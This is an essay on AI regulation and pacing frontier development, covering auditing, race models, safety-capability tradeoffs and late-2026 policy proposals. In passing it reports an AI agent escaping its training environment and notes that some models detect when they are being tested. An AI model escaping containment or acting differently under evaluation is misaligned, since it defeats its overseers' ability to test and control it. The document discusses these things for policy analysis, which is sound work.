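AISI can't legally force a company to hand over a model. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that its work on safeguards with Anthropic and OpenAI relied on deep access, including to non-public tools and details. In September 2026 the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had already declined to submit a model once that month. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI got its access back after 17 days. Even a short gap could matter if a company released a model during it, and a tester who fears losing access has a reason to be lenient.

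One remedy is a legal right of access. The AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models so that it, or independent experts it appoints, can evaluate them. This power is too new for anyone to know how well it works, and a legal right can't guarantee the willing help that AISI got from companies' engineers.

Private auditing is another remedy. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the audits. It also lets each company hire its own auditor, who may want the company's business again next year.

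A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how to fix that last problem. Factories there had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues arranged for some factories to get randomly assigned auditors instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and their readings were rechecked at random. They were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. A central body could assign auditors to AI developers in the same way. But rechecking their work would be harder than remeasuring smoke from a chimney, because few organisations have the staff and computing power to repeat a test of the most advanced models.

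## Does the claim hold for the most advanced AI?

Audits only help if developers have time to fix what the auditors find. The hardest objection to the claim that a rule can raise capability and safety together is about this time:

1. Catastrophic risk grows with frontier capability.
2. Safeguards against that risk take time to develop.
3. A rule that speeds up AI brings dangerous capabilities forward, which leaves less time for safeguards.
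4. Such a rule can therefore raise catastrophic risk even if it makes every product safer.

When a rule speeds up both AI capability and safeguards, its effect on safety depends on which it speeds up more. Suppose developers will reach a dangerous level of capability in 40 months and will have adequate safeguards in 36. If a new rule brings the capability forward by six months and the safeguards by one, the capability arrives in month 34 and the safeguards in month 35, leaving a month without adequate protection. If the rule instead brings the safeguards forward by seven months, they arrive five months before the capability, up from four without the rule.

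### Does more capability mean more danger?

Malicious users can do more harm with a more capable model. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control AI. One of them, Dawn Song of Meta, added that AI agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software. But defenders can use the same skill to find and fix those flaws first. Whether total harm rises depends partly on who gets the model first and how quickly people install the fixes.

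In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the danger comes more from the power people give an AI system than from its capability. They would put most defences against misuse outside the model, for example in email filters that catch fraudulent messages however clever their author.

This argument is weaker for loss of control, because a model can cause trouble before anyone deploys it. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from the closed computer environment where the company was training it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A review that begins when a product goes on sale would come too late to prevent such an accident.

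The first premise therefore needs a qualification: risk grows with capability unless safeguards improve fast enough to keep up. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, similarly argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow their progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

### How much time do safeguards need?

Nobody knows whether the claim holds for the most advanced AI. Amodei has suggested that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, thinks it would take many years to learn how to safely build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives this as the project's main reason for wanting an agreement with China, since the American lead over China is much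 shorter than that.

AI might also speed up safety research. *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to build an automated AI researcher and use it to work on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. If safety research accelerates as much as everything else, faster progress doesn't have to shrink the margin. But people would have to check the system's work because they wouldn't know whether they could trust it, and they can't check any faster than they do now.

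Some faults also appear only in very capable models, so researchers can't study them in advance. An extra year now may be less useful than three months between building such a model and using it to build the next one.

### Would a rule for products speed up the frontier?

Most of the rules that have worked well in other industries affect products, not research. A standard for CV-sorting software doesn't directly improve the best models, but it can make the software easier to sell, which brings in revenue that pays for larger models. If training budgets triple every year, a rule that raises them by 10 per cent lets developers reach each level of spending about a month sooner. A rule for sepsis tools alone would have a far smaller effect.

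Delaying sales is also a poor way to gain time, because a company waiting for approval can use its unreleased model to help develop the next one.

The third premise is therefore weak for narrow product rules but much stronger for policies that give frontier developers more money, data or computing power, such as broad exemptions from the law or faster permits for data centres.

### Safety work that made models more useful

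One reply to the objection is that safety and capability research overlap. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better answer in each pair. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to produce answers the second one scores highly.

Paul Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern version in 2017, partly to give AI goals that are hard to write down. They used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In 2022 OpenAI applied the technique to GPT-3, a language model. Human reviewers preferred answers from a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The models trained this way also invented facts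 about half as often when they worked from a supplied text. They did worse on some standard tests, though OpenAI reduced that loss by mixing in some of the original training.

In this case, safety research improved both the performance and the safety of a deployed product, though no regulator required it. Its effect on catastrophic risk is harder to judge. OpenAI used the same technique to build ChatGPT, whose success drew heavy investment into AI. Christiano argued in 2023 that the technique had done little to speed up the field, because companies would soon have found other ways to make their models useful. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that by November 2026 Christiano was warning that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and calling for a pause.

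### When developers spend the safety gain

Robert Trager and co-authors built the safety-performance tradeoff model, which describes how a safety advance can increase risk. Developers compete for a prize, and each divides its resources between safety and performance. Higher performance improves a developer's chance of winning but makes its AI harder to keep safe. When researchers find a way to make AI safe with fewer resources, developers can either benefit from the lower risk or use the saved resources to increase performance further.

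A simpler example with a single developer shows how much this can matter. Let c be the capability the developer chooses, which earns it c in profit. The chance of a disaster is rc², so it rises faster than capability, and a disaster costs the developer 10. Its expected payoff is:

c − 10rc²

If r is 0.05, the developer does best with a capability of 1, and the chance of disaster is 5 per cent. If a safety discovery then halves r to 0.025, the chance of disaster at the same capability would fall to 2.5 per cent. But the developer now does best with a capability of 2, which raises the chance of disaster to 10 per cent, twice what it was before the discovery. The developer's expected payoff also doubles, from 0.5 to 1.

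Suppose a disaster would also cost everyone else 20. The developer and everyone else together already had an expected loss of 0.5, and the discovery raises it to 1. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would choose a much lower capability, and the discovery would then benefit society overall. But no company could pay for all the harm from a real catastrophe.

The result depends on profit continuing to rise with capability. If extra capability soon stopped being profitable, the developer would keep more of the gain as safety. Under a legal capability limit of 1, it would keep all of the gain as safety. Subsidies for safety research are therefore more likely to reduce catastrophic risk if something else restrains capability.

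### Learning from use, and earning trust

Supporters of faster deployment reply that many faults only show up once people use a system. Tests are limited, partly because some models can detect when they are being tested. If developers kept everything secret for three years and then released something far more powerful, nobody else would have had any practice dealing with it.

This is a good argument for releasing models gradually while their mistakes are small and reversible, but learning from accidents doesn't work if nobody can recover from the accident. Gradual release also requires enough time between models to fix faults. If it takes six months to find and repair a fault and a new model arrives every two months, developers may build three more models with the same fault before fixing the first.

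Buyers have little reason to pay for safety when the harm would fall on strangers, as most of the harm from a catastrophe would. This weakens another reply, that safety pays for itself because people won't adopt AI they distrust.

A better reply is that each developer may want to spend more on safety but fear that its rivals will overtake it. A rule that binds all of them removes that fear, much as the pairs of safety floors act as a commitment device between a developer and a specialist. But the rule does this by letting developers slow down without falling behind their rivals. It can therefore leave them and the public better off while making frontier capability grow more slowly than it would have without the rule.

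### A race in which sanctions can backfire

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines when such a rule helps. In its model, two teams race for a large prize. A team that skips safety precautions works faster, but it may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. If both teams finish together, they share the prize. If only one skips the precautions, it finishes first and wins all of it.

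Their formulas give the results below for a prize of 100, when a reckless team works 1.5 times as fast as a careful one. The figures are each team's average gain during the time a careful race would take, excluding the cost of precautions and the small profits along the way.

| Chance of disaster if reckless | Each team, both careful | Each team, both reckless | Reckless team against a careful one |
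|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 |
| 50% | 50 | 37.5 | 75 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 |

With this speed advantage, individual and collective interests conflict when the risk is between about 33 and 78 per cent. At 50 per cent, for example, both teams would be better off if both were careful, but each gains by being reckless whatever the other does, because a careful team gets nothing against a reckless one. Sanctions can help here. At 20 per cent, two reckless teams do better than two careful ones, so a sanction reduces the total benefit. At 90 per cent, a team whose rival is careful does better by being careful too, so there is less need for a sanction.

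The length of the race also matters. These results are for a short race, in which the final prize is worth far more than the profits along the way. An earlier version of the model, from 2020, also covered long races, and under some conditions a regulator would do better to encourage risk-taking than to punish it. A regulator therefore has to know both the risk and the likely length of the race, but it knows neither early on.

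To avoid this, Han and colleagues propose voluntary commitments. Teams can agree to be careful, and if one breaks the agreement, its rival or an outside body punishes it. Teams that never agreed face no penalty. In the model, this raises safety in the middle range more than punishment alone does, without stopping useful risk-taking when the danger is low.

The model is a poor fit for catastrophic risk because a reckless team loses only its own gains in a disaster. Suppose a disaster also caused a loss of 1,000 to the rest of the world. At a 20 per cent risk, each team would still gain an extra 10 by being reckless, but it would impose an expected loss of at least 200 on everyone else. Outsiders would then most need to restrain the teams that refuse to commit.

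### The case for speed

People who want AI to advance quickly can accept that it is dangerous. Their best argument is that a careful developer can't slow the whole field by slowing itself. If it stops, a less careful rival catches up and makes the important decisions. A lead also gives a company time for safety work that would otherwise put it behind its rival. If it is nine months ahead, it can spend six months on that work and still be first.

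The same reasoning applies to countries. In the submission to the US government that Abiri examines, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Amodei wants slower progress, but his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Delay can also lead to deaths. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would mean about 8 billion. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if the extra safety research cut the chance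 of such a catastrophe by more than 0.075 percentage points. Someone who expects a smaller reduction should prefer speed.

Abiri answers the argument about countries by saying that AI capabilities spread within months, so a country that gives up safety for speed gets only a brief lead in return for a lasting sacrifice. This is persuasive for ordinary products, but less so if AI soon automates AI research, because a developer that does this a few months early might pull far ahead. The lead would also have to be secure. If a rival can steal a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which are needed to run it), faster progress helps both sides.

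Competition is a good reason not to slow down alone, but it is compatible with an agreement that slows everyone. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* made the same point about competitive pressure and concluded that the US government should support international work on tools for slowing development. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the company Safe Superintelligence, said this would work only if countries did it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that developers use, disagreed with calls to slow down, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026).

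### Slowing capability or setting conditions

By late 2026, developers and politicians had made several proposals for the most advanced AI. Some would slow progress even for careful developers. Others would let developers continue at full speed if they met certain conditions.

| Proposal | What it asks for | Effect on frontier capability |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside companies | Evidence that each model is safe enough | Sets conditions |
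| Amodei: a waiting period | 60 to 90 days before a new model can help improve later ones | Slows it |
| OpenAI: capability limits | Adequate safeguards before developers pass each limit | Sets conditions, and stops progress until developers meet them |
| AI Futures Project: a pause and a deal with China | A halt to AI research, then a negotiated slowdown | Stops it, then slows it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | Stops it |
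| Manchester Compact | Human oversight, disclosure and independent checks | Sets conditions |

**Amodei's waiting period.** Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The fourth principle would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models, and the fifth would pace frontier development more generally.

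Amodei writes that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, and that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

Anthropic has begun to follow some of these principles voluntarily. As an experiment, after training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay.

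The AI Futures Project used its own forecasting model to estimate how much time these steps would gain. According to Lifland, these are the median results:

| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

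The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, a third of the shorter period Amodei hoped for.

The effects are small because researchers keep working with the previous model while they wait, and it is only slightly worse. If each new model makes research 20 per cent faster than the one before, researchers who are always one model behind work about 17 per cent more slowly, so a year's progress takes them about 14 and a half months. All of these estimates are very uncertain, since nobody has observed AI automating its own research.

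*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since six weeks can erase a good part of Anthropic's lead while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland's estimate also leaves out any benefit from better security.

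Critics want AI development to slow much more. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near a cliff and says the driver has to stop the car. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, development would resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing.

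**OpenAI's proposed limits.** In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. They also proposed on 30 November that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers could pass each limit once they had shown that their safeguards were adequate. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify where this limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

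A limit like this gives developers a commercial reason to do safety research, because better monitoring lets them build more capable models. Of all the proposals, it comes closest to making safety and capability rise together. But it also has the problem that Trager and co-authors warn about, because developers use each safety gain to increase capability. Catastrophic risk falls only if the required safeguards reduce it by more than the extra capability increases it.

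OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Those losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1.

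Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls the loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Each company also measures the loss on its own private code, so the numbers aren't comparable between companies. And a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

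The history of OpenAI's models supports the first of these criticisms. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit at GPT-4's level would therefore have allowed most of the progress in between. Ivanov (2026) estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that models with published weights improved about 52 per cent as fast as the best such models even when their perplexity stayed the same. At that rate, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a limit. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because developers would put more effort into what the limit didn't cover.

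Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence and AI with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. Casar has since named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. Either ban would give up some frontier capability to reduce the risk of catastrophe, so neither is an example of regulation that improves both capability and safety.

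The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, also wants people to keep control of AI but has not proposed a ban. His office announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. As described so far, it would let developers that met these conditions advance as fast as they liked. Even these conditions may be hard to agree on, because the United States belongs to the G20 and President Trump opposes robust regulation.
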